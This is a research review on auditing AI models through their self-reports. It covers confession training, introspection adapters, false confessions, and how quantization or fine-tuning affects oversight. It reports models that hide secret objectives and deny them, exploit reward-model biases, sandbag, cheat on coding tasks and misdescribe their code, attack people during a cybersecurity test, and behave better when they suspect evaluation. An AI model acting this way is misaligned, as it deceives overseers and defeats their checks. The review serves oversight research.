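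OpenAI's confessions method (Joglekar et al., 2025) has a model write a separate confession after its main answer. Training rewards the confession for honesty and the answer for performing the task, so a model that cheats doesn't lose its task reward by admitting it. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale et al., 2026) reports that models trained this way rarely failed to confess when they had misbehaved. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) objects that the method covers only a narrow class of behaviours, which the developers choose at training time.

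Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used a simpler method called self-report fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the assistant answers a school-level question, rightly or wrongly, and then truthfully says whether its answer was correct. The model learns by imitating these examples, without a separate reward for honesty.

The test was very different. The system prompt gave the model a secret objective, such as sharing a user's location with an outside email address, and told it to keep the objective confidential. When the researchers questioned the original GPT-4.1 after the task, it always denied having one. They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision (the share of admissions that are true) with the detection rate:

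F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

The original model scored 0 and the fine-tuned model scored 0.98, with false positives in at most 1% of control runs. The fine-tuned model also revealed 28–100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none.

The fine-tuned model's answers are evidence that it was more willing to admit things, not that it knew itself better, because the hidden objective was written in the prompt. It detected hidden objectives almost as well when Li and colleagues questioned it about the original GPT-4.1's transcripts instead of its own. It had also become less obedient, following the system prompt over a conflicting user request 61% of the time instead of 72%. This may have made it more willing to break the instruction to keep a secret, although the researchers doubt that this was the main cause.

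The effect depended more on the details of the training than on its subject. It largely disappeared when the researchers trained the model to admit errors already placed in the conversation, without also training it to make them. It also largely disappeared when they used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong and trained it to say correctly whether its answers were right. Much of the effect returned when they trained it to say whether it believed its answers were right. The model seems to have learned to report its beliefs rather than to grade answers.

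### A separate role for the reporter

An assistant's other training can conflict with honest reporting, so some researchers assign the reporting to a second role within the same network. Dietz and colleagues put an "honest persona" in an adapter that stays off while the assistant answers, so it can't affect the answer. The software then switches the adapter on, and the persona grades the answer pass or fail.

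To make the training data, the researchers ran models on each task with a neutral system prompt and with one designed to provoke misbehaviour such as flattery. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could see both prompts, wrote the reviews for the adapter to imitate. After filtering, the data contained 28,321 examples on 11 topics.

They tested the persona on a version of Llama 3.3 70B from an Anthropic auditing exercise. It had been trained to exploit invented biases in a reward model, for instance by mentioning countries' populations unnecessarily, and to deny doing so. Without the persona, it never admitted this. The best persona caught 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the clean ones. An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B caught only 46.1%, since it had no knowledge of the invented biases. Leaving reward hacking and related topics out of the training data did not change overall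 accuracy.

On Qwen3-14B, accuracy was 93.9% on topics in the training data and 90.6% on others. But the persona was very inaccurate on fabricated statistics unless it had trained on them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false, in which case the persona would have no representation of falsehood to detect. The persona can also be vulnerable to jailbreaks aimed directly at it.

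The best personas, which were 96% accurate overall, reprocessed the whole conversation with the adapter on, so they did not use the exact activations behind the original answer. Versions that did use them were 85–87% accurate overall. The 96% result therefore shows that the persona can use knowledge stored in the model's weights, but not that it can access the state that produced a particular answer.

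*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* describes an "observer" role in Qwen3.6-27B. The observer first learned from examples to predict the assistant's answers and to identify hidden traits behind them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for predicting how an edit to the prompt would change the assistant's behaviour, using a Brier score computed from the assistant's actual responses.

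Across tests that included flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks, the observer had an average AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.776 for asking the assistant directly and 0.828 for showing the transcript to an outside model. Two larger models trained on the same data as the observer scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the paper presents as evidence of privileged access. However, both did worse than the outside model, which had no such training, so their low scores may instead mean that the training suited them badly.

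### Describing what fine-tuning taught

Introspection adapters are for changes that the prompt doesn't mention. The idea comes from *Diff Interpretation Tuning*, the method in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025). Researchers fine-tune many copies of one model, each with a known behaviour, and train a single adapter to make every copy describe its own. If W is the original weights, Δᵢ the change made to copy i and A the adapter, the reporting model has the weights

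W + Δᵢ + A

The copies receive the same questions and share W and A, so Δᵢ is the only source of information about which behaviour to report. Because the order of addition makes no difference, A can be seen as a reporting skill added to a changed model, or Δᵢ as a change to a model that already has the skill.

*Introspection Adapters* applied this to hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B with behaviours such as downplaying fire risks or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. The adapter was first trained to imitate correct descriptions of these behaviours, then given preference training with DPO to favour accurate descriptions over inaccurate ones.

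The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and further trained to deny it. An AI investigator with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. This was a lenient test, because the investigator had ten guesses per model. Used alone, the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

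It also gave partial accounts of more complicated models. For the reward-hacking Llama, it described 16 of 52 trained habits, while the model alone reported 2. It never stated the goal behind those habits, scoring well with the reward model. For nine models fine-tuned to answer harmful requests written in code, a summary of its reports identified the missing refusals 57.8% of the time, but the reports never mentioned the code.

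### False confessions

*Introspection Adapters* reports a high false positive rate. When a model has none of the behaviours in the training set, the adapter often makes it claim to have one, especially if the model has not been fine-tuned.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, including a control with no hidden behaviour. With an introspection adapter, 59% of all responses confidently described the wrong behaviour, and for two of the models nearly every response did. The rate might be lower with a larger model, since scale was the most important factor in the original work.

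Their alternative trains a new adapter for each model, using that model's fine-tuning data. It pushes the activations during a self-report towards the average difference between the model's activations on that data and on ordinary prompts. This cut the share of invented behaviours to 29%. The share of questions that got a correct report in at least one of five tries rose from 39% to 66%. An auditor can't use the method without the fine-tuning data or something similar.

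Models can confess falsely without any training to confess. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B about four traits that nobody had trained into it, and it admitted to them in 17.5–20% of its answers. Two Qwen models did so in 0–2.5%. One of the traits was inventing citations, which an ordinary model may really do, so some of these confessions could be true. Many auditing studies use this Llama model, so researchers need to subtract its baseline confession rate before attributing confessions to a training method.

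Detail doesn't necessarily make a confession more credible. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no implanted behaviour gave a specific account of misaligned goals. Its claims were generally about maximising engagement and data collection, and the details depended largely on the question.

The start of an answer can also determine the rest. In an informal forum analysis of the Llama introspection adapter, a misleading opening made models with known behaviours misreport them almost every time. A neutral opening led the unmodified model to claim behaviours it did not have, with or without the adapter, so the adapter was not the only cause.

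The same analysis matched the adapter's detection rate by steering the model with a vector for the role of a spy, which was unrelated to the hidden behaviours. This suggests that the adapter works partly by putting the model in a more forthcoming role. *Introspection Adapters* offers some support, since adding a single trained vector at one layer of Qwen3-14B more than doubled the rate of correct reports. However, the spy-steered model could give long, general answers that were likely to contain a match by luck, so it may have been less accurate than the adapter despite the equal detection rate.

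### Training models to notice steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to detect and name injected concepts. They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The training set also included runs with no injection, runs with random noise, and prompts that suggested the wrong concept.

After training, the best model, Qwen2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections of new concepts, up from 7.9% before, and named 71.2% correctly. Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3% of injections after training. No model gave a false positive in the main test, although Gemma 2 9B had false positive rates of 4–6% in a smaller test that varied the position of the injection.

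The detectors worked on new concepts but not on all new kinds of vector. The researchers made vectors for Gemma 2 9B in several ways, scaled them to the same length, and compared their directions with those of the training method:

| How the vector was made | Cosine with the training method's vector | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages (used in training) | 1.00 | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
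| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

A linear detector would behave this way, as the earlier calculation for probes implies. An added vector at a cosine of 0.29 to the detector's direction has less than a third of the effect of an equally long vector along that direction. The last row is less surprising, because the models apparently learned from the training set to ignore random noise. A trained model that reports no steering may therefore have been steered with a kind of vector it never learned to detect.

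Learning to detect steering did not help the models resist it. The researchers steered five of them towards wrong answers to trivia questions, and in every case the trained version gave the intended wrong answer more often than the original, by 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points. This was partly because strong steering made the original models write nonsense, while the trained ones stayed fluent. Training also weakened refusals. Without steering, Qwen2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23%.

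Some models became much less capable. Gemma's score on school maths, for example, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Scaling the adapter's weights to 90% raised it to 33.2% without reducing detection.

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained small Llama models on the ten-sentence location task described earlier. Averaged over layers and strengths, the 1-billion-weight model's accuracy rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. The larger models gained less, with the 8-billion-weight model rising from 16.8% to 28.3%. Training with random vectors instead of concepts raised the smallest model's accuracy only to 14.9%.

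Hahami and colleagues also report that the skill transferred to judging which of two injections was stronger, citing a rise in the smallest model's accuracy from 30.2% to 52.2%. But guessing would score 50%, so the training may only have removed a tendency to choose the weaker one.

### Reading a state or recognising a familiar case

The adapters that read quantization and pain states had only learned to label internal patterns seen in training, so they failed on new quantization methods and new emotions.

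When researchers applied an introspection adapter to two models that deliberately underperformed on tests, 33.0% of the reports mentioned some kind of underperformance, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not deliberately underperform. But the reports usually said that the model needed a password to perform well, which was true of the adapter's training examples but not of these two models. Adding harmless role-play to the training set lowered the average rate of correct reports about misaligned AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because the adapter learned to expect harmless behaviour.

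Other results suggest that the training teaches more than the labels themselves. The adapter described many AuditBench behaviours that were unlike those in its training set. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained reporters for five checkpoints of a model that was learning to switch to French after a hidden trigger. The reporters answered at most 8% of questions correctly at the two checkpoints where the model did not yet switch reliably, and more than half at the three later ones. A reporter that merely repeated the fine-tuning data should have done equally well at every checkpoint.

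### When the model changes again

A reporter trained on one set of models may fail on a model with the same behaviour but different fine-tuning settings. Kutsyk and Zieliński taught Qwen3-14B each of five behaviours in two ways, once with the settings used to train the introspection adapter and once with a larger fine-tuning adapter. These are the shares of questions that drew at least one correct report from the introspection adapter:

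| Behaviour | Familiar settings | Larger adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting French phrases | 100% | 10% |
| Switching to French | 13% | 0% |
| Telling obvious lies | 16% | 8% |
| Giving dangerous advice | 34% | 37% |
| Promoting German nationalism | 0% | 33% |

The first row shows that a good result on one version can be misleading. The larger adapter left the last ten layers unchanged, but including them did not restore the reports. The other rows show no consistent pattern, so an auditor could not have predicted which settings would cause problems.

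Training on a wider range of real models may help. Yoshida and colleagues trained adapters to describe the unplanned safety changes in the public fine-tuned models they had collected. These adapters also worked on new models and new safety categories. The best version took the output of the original weights and the effect of fine-tuning as separate inputs, so it can't be used directly on a model whose owner has merged the two.

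A model's self-reports can also stay accurate as its behaviour changes. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change without a particular cue, such as a hint from the user. The explanations used for training came from the original model and stayed fixed, but training shifted the model's behaviour slightly. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour in 79%, 82% and 63% of cases on three tasks.

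This happened only when the training also penalised changes in behaviour:

loss = explanation error + λ × divergence from the original behaviour

With λ = 0, behaviour changed more, and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. Guo and colleagues found that explanations also followed changes caused by other training done at the same time. They did not test what happens when explanation training ends and fine-tuning continues, as usually happens when an operator adapts a finished model.

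The observer in Qwen3.6-27B performed almost as well after a milder change to the assistant, caused by the observer's own training. Its AUROC was 0.899 on the altered assistant's transcripts, compared with 0.907 on the original's. The training included steps to keep the assistant close to its original behaviour, so this result is weak evidence of how the observer would perform after a large change.

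No published study appears to have trained a model to report its behaviour and then tested the reports after quantization. Izawa and colleagues built an adapter that worked at several precisions, but they trained it on all of them, and its only task was to identify the precision. A direct test would attach one introspection adapter to AuditBench models at each precision and check that each model still has its hidden behaviour. It would also need copies without hidden behaviour, because quantization could increase false confessions as well as suppress true ones.

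## Using self-reports in oversight after a model has been altered

Companies already act on what models report about themselves, sometimes when the model has been compressed, fine-tuned or re-prompted since it was tested. Anyone who relies on such a report needs to know how the deployed model differs from the tested one, and how much an admission or a denial should change their mind.

### Current uses

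The most routine use of self-reports is the confidence threshold, which sends a model's less confident answers to a person or a stronger model but lets confident mistakes through. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's tests at release, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

Monitoring uses self-reports less directly. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes monitoring as a way to catch mistakes and unauthorised actions and to trigger automated safeguards or human review. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the monitor is now commonly another language model that reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. The reasoning is a self-report wherever the agent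 describes its own plans or doubts.

Investigators also interview models. After Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* recreated the situation, asked the model about the scope of the test and compared its answers with its actions.

Welfare interviews ask a model how it regards its own situation. The welfare assessment in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 included the model's task preferences. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic ran automated welfare interviews and also used probes for emotions. Opus 5's self-rated sentiment was among the highest and most consistent of any model Anthropic had evaluated. But its apparent mood in training, deployment and behavioural audits was similar to that of earlier models, so the ratings may have risen without a matching change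 in anything else.

Opus 5's most frequent concern was the reliability of its own self-reports, which it calls unreliable 97% of the time, according to Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 5*. This caveat comes with nearly every report, so it can't be used to identify which reports are wrong. The 97% rate could still serve as a baseline, because a large fall after fine-tuning would show that how the model describes itself had changed.

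### How the deployed model can differ

Operators who compress a model usually check that its benchmark score hasn't dropped. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those, the two versions got different questions right. A matching score therefore doesn't show that the compressed model is still confident in the right answers.

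Even the number of bits doesn't identify a model very closely. Singh compared two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B, made with different methods, on 1,000 school maths problems. Their scores differed by only 0.58 percentage points, but 9.1% of the answers went from right to wrong between one version and the other, and 8.5% from wrong to right. In five of eight such comparisons, changing only the sample text used for compression reversed which method scored higher.

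When a company fine-tunes a model on its own data after the developer has tested it, the developer's calibration figures don't cover the fine-tuned model. Shihab and colleagues' fixed threshold, for example, became much less reliable after further training.

A product can also combine several models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 launched with another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answering queries on some sensitive topics, in under 5% of sessions on average. A confidence threshold fitted to Fable's answers would then apply to Opus's answers too, probably on just the topics where mistakes matter most. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), these later versions are also one underlying model with different safeguards. Test results for one configuration may therefore not apply to the other.

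### What an admission or a denial is worth

Suppose one altered model in ten is harmful. Asked about it, half of the harmful models admit it, and 1% of the harmless ones wrongly do so. Among 1,000 models, 50 of the 100 harmful ones and 9 of the 900 harmless ones make an admission. The probability that a model is harmful, given that it admits it, is

P = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of models that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Here it comes to 50/59, or about 85%. The other 941 models deny being harmful, and 50 of them are. A denial therefore lowers the probability only from 10% to about 5%.

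The assumed detection rate is not far-fetched. Three of the six harmful datasets that Weckauff and colleagues used produced models that identified with the misaligned description, and the other three produced models that rejected it. The false positive rate is more doubtful, and most of the value of an admission depends on it:

| Invented case | Harmful models that admit it | Harmless models that admit it | Chance of harm after an admission | Chance of harm after a denial |
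|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50% | 1% | 85% | 5.3% |
| Some false confessions | 50% | 5% | 53% | 5.5% |
| Many false confessions | 50% | 20% | 22% | 6.5% |
| Self-description repaired, harm not | 5% | 1% | 36% | 9.6% |
| Very good reporter | 95% | 1% | 91% | 0.6% |

A false positive rate of 20% is realistic for some models, since the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B gives false admissions about that often. An admission in that row still doubles the probability that the model is harmful, which is reason to investigate, but the model is more likely harmless than not. The fourth row resembles the small trivia model that Vaugrante and colleagues retrained, whose self-reports improved much more than its behaviour did. A denial from such a model is almost no evidence that it is harmless.

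*Introspection Adapters* reports a detection rate of 33.0% and a false positive rate of 15.8% for claims of deliberate underperformance. At those rates, one such claim would raise a 10% probability of deliberate underperformance only to about 19%, a weaker result than in the starting case.

Asking more questions can make an admission less informative. If a harmless model has a 1% chance of a false admission on each of ten independent questions, and an auditor counts any admission, the false positive rate is nearly 10%. The extra questions raise the detection rate only if harmful models sometimes admit later what they first denied. If 10% of models are harmful, and half of those always admit it while half never do, an admission raises the probability of harm to 85% with one question but only 37% with ten.

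The starting probability matters just as much. If only one model in 1,000 is harmful, an admission under the original rates raises the probability that the model is harmful from 0.1% to about 5%. When an auditor screens a large collection of mostly harmless models, most confessions will therefore be false.

### The arguments on each side

Anyone who can send a model a message can ask it for a self-report, whereas probes require access to activations, which customers of a closed model normally lack. Interpreting the answers takes more work because it requires many control runs on harmless models. Even 300 such runs without a false admission are compatible with a false-admission rate of up to about 1%. The runs should also come from several harmless models, since 300 answers from one copy mainly show how that copy behaves. An operator can reuse the control results until the model changes again.

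Some self-reports do reflect an alteration. Self-assessed harm did in Vaugrante and colleagues' models, and stated confidence did in Ferrara's Qwen2.5-7B. Both changes were visible only in comparison with an unaltered model, and an auditor who receives only the fine-tuned model may have nothing to compare it with.

Training can also improve reports. It gave a signal on the two deliberately underperforming models for which *Introspection Adapters* found the 33.0% rate, and which ten earlier methods had failed to identify reliably. Larger models learned the skill better. On new examples of familiar kinds of behaviour, the share of correct reports rose from 37.7% in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% in one with 14 billion. But trained models make false confessions, and the training works less well on changes unlike those in its data. That may be acceptable to an operator who expects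 a known kind of change, but it is a serious weakness for one looking for a change nobody has described.

Self-reports leave out much of what happens in a network. For one class of alteration in models of up to 15 billion weights, Ferrara concludes that overseers can get a signal by reading activations but have so far got none by asking the model. This would be too strong as a general claim, since Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got clear signals from a larger model by changing the prompt. But an operator can't easily know in advance which prompt will work, and some of the best prompts in that study described the alteration wrongly.

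Denials also depend on the subject of the training, as the split between Weckauff and colleagues' datasets shows. An operator who knows that subject can partly correct for this by training a few test models on harmful data of the same kind and counting how many admit to the training. If nearly all of them deny it, a denial from the real model should hardly count. The operator can't do this if someone else did the fine-tuning and didn't disclose the data.

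Steering can easily set a model's self-report, as Miao and Ungar did with stated confidence. Kumaran found that such steering can also change whether a model stands by its answers, which is a partial defence of these reports. Steering also requires access to the network, which an ordinary user of a hosted model lacks, but the operator and anyone who fine-tunes the model have it. Fine-tuning can shift a model's self-description too, as it did when Weckauff and colleagues used examples about consciousness.

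Self-reports are easier to defend as one source of leads for an investigation than as grounds for declaring a model safe, because the arguments for using them mostly concern admissions and the arguments against mostly concern denials.

### Checks before relying on a report

Calibration figures should come from the version of the model that users will get, with the same precision, adapter, system prompt and answer-reading software. When Singh changed only the filter that extracted answers from one model's output, measured accuracy on school maths rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Quantization mainly stopped Ferdous's small image model from giving a confidence number at all. An operator should therefore record the share of unreadable replies separately from the calibration error.

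A modest test set is enough to find a large shift. If 90 of 100 answers above a threshold are right, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, and with 400 answers it is about 3. Showing that an altered model is equivalent to the original takes more. For accuracy, Singh gives the number of questions as

n = D × (2.49 / m)²

where D is the share of questions that exactly one of the two versions gets right, and m is the largest difference the operator will accept. The constant allows for a 5% chance of wrongly declaring two models equivalent and an 80% chance of confirming it when their true accuracies are the same. The two 4-bit Qwen versions disagreed on 17.7% of questions, so confirming that they match to within 2 points would take about 2,730 questions, against the 1,000 that Singh ran. Halving the margin to 1 point would take four times as many.

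Calibration error can improve while confidence becomes less useful, as happened with Kurz and colleagues' 3-bit Idefics3. An operator should therefore also check AUROC, and check the error rate above the confidence threshold actually in use to see how many errors will get past the reviewers.

Any question about an alteration should also be asked in sham runs, where nothing has been altered. Without them, Ferrara's Mistral-7B would seem very good at detecting changes, although it reported a change almost as often when there was none. The equivalent in an audit of a fine-tuned model is to ask the original model and copies fine-tuned on harmless data the same questions. The harmless copies matter because Costa and Vicente found that even training on secure code made models' questionnaire answers much less consistent.

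The operator also needs a text-only control. If an observer that sees only the text does as well as the altered model, the model's report may still be correct, but the operator could have got the answer without asking the model. Ferrara also describes a version of the question in which the model can't see the task or its own output, which helps separate what it can report about its earlier computation from what it can infer by rereading.

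Overseers should then compare the self-report with the model's behaviour, which is how the investigators of Mythos 5 found attacks that contradicted the model's own answers. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gives another example, though describes the results as tentative. Automated graders had flagged some of Claude Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, and the model's explanations were plausible enough that peralice first took the flags for errors. But the code used different numbers from those the model had described, and the difference was large enough to change what the solution did. Behavioural evidence can also change a developer's own assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, citing uncertainty after incidents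 in cybersecurity evaluations.

Operators with access to activations can add a probe. Izawa and colleagues' probe could distinguish quantized copies whose self-reports barely differed. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when an agent exploits flaws in how a task is scored, and describes probes built to detect that signal while the model runs. A probe also needs testing on the altered model, because an alteration can shift the pattern that the probe learned to recognise.

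Anyone planning to use an introspection adapter should train it before the model is altered, if possible. In *Introspection Adapters*, an adapter trained on a clean model reported two behaviours in 22–26% of responses after fine-tuning introduced them. An adapter trained on a model that already had the same behaviours reported them in only 8–10% of responses.

### Models that suspect a test

All of these checks assume that a model answers a tester as it would answer a user. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases during testing before its release. This need not change its behaviour, but Anthropic's own audit looked for cases where it did. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored the evidence. The audit found that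 awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no indication of how the awareness changed behaviour, or by how much.

For the forum post on Fable 5.2, peralice took an environment designed to tempt models into cheating and added a line labelling the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 had predicted that it would cheat 7% of the time, the prediction would have been right with the label but 27 percentage points too low without it. Comparing a self-report with behaviour can therefore give false reassurance if both come from an obvious test, so it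 is better to compare the report with records from ordinary use.

Suspicion of a test could weaken interviews in the same way. Suppose the harmful models in the earlier example admit to being harmful 50% of the time when they don't suspect a test, but only 10% of the time when they do. If they suspect a test in 43% of interviews, a model that denies being harmful still has a 7% chance of being harmful. If they suspect one in 96% of interviews, that chance is 9%, close to the 10% chance before the interview. These admission rates are invented, and no published study appears to have measured how suspicion of a test changes the self-reports of altered models.

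Asking a model whether it suspects a test is not reliable, because it may suspect one without mentioning it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports such cases in Claude Opus 4.6, found with a tool that translates activations into text. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activation, but training does not directly require the description to be true.

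Researchers can also steer a model away from suspecting that it is being tested. The 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes experiments in which Anthropic inhibited the model's internal representations of being evaluated and observed the effects on its behaviour. Such steering is itself an alteration, so if a model admits to something under it, the auditor needs to know whether a random vector of similar impact would have produced the same admission.

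Developers are turning to tools that read activations partly because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team says in the same update that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

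Altering a model may add to the problem, because a translator trained on the original's activations could misread those of a quantized or fine-tuned copy, much as Izawa and colleagues' adapter misread copies made with unfamiliar methods. The second half of the tool offers a partial check. If it rebuilds the altered model's activations much less accurately than the original's, the translator probably needs retraining before anyone uses it to judge the model's reports.
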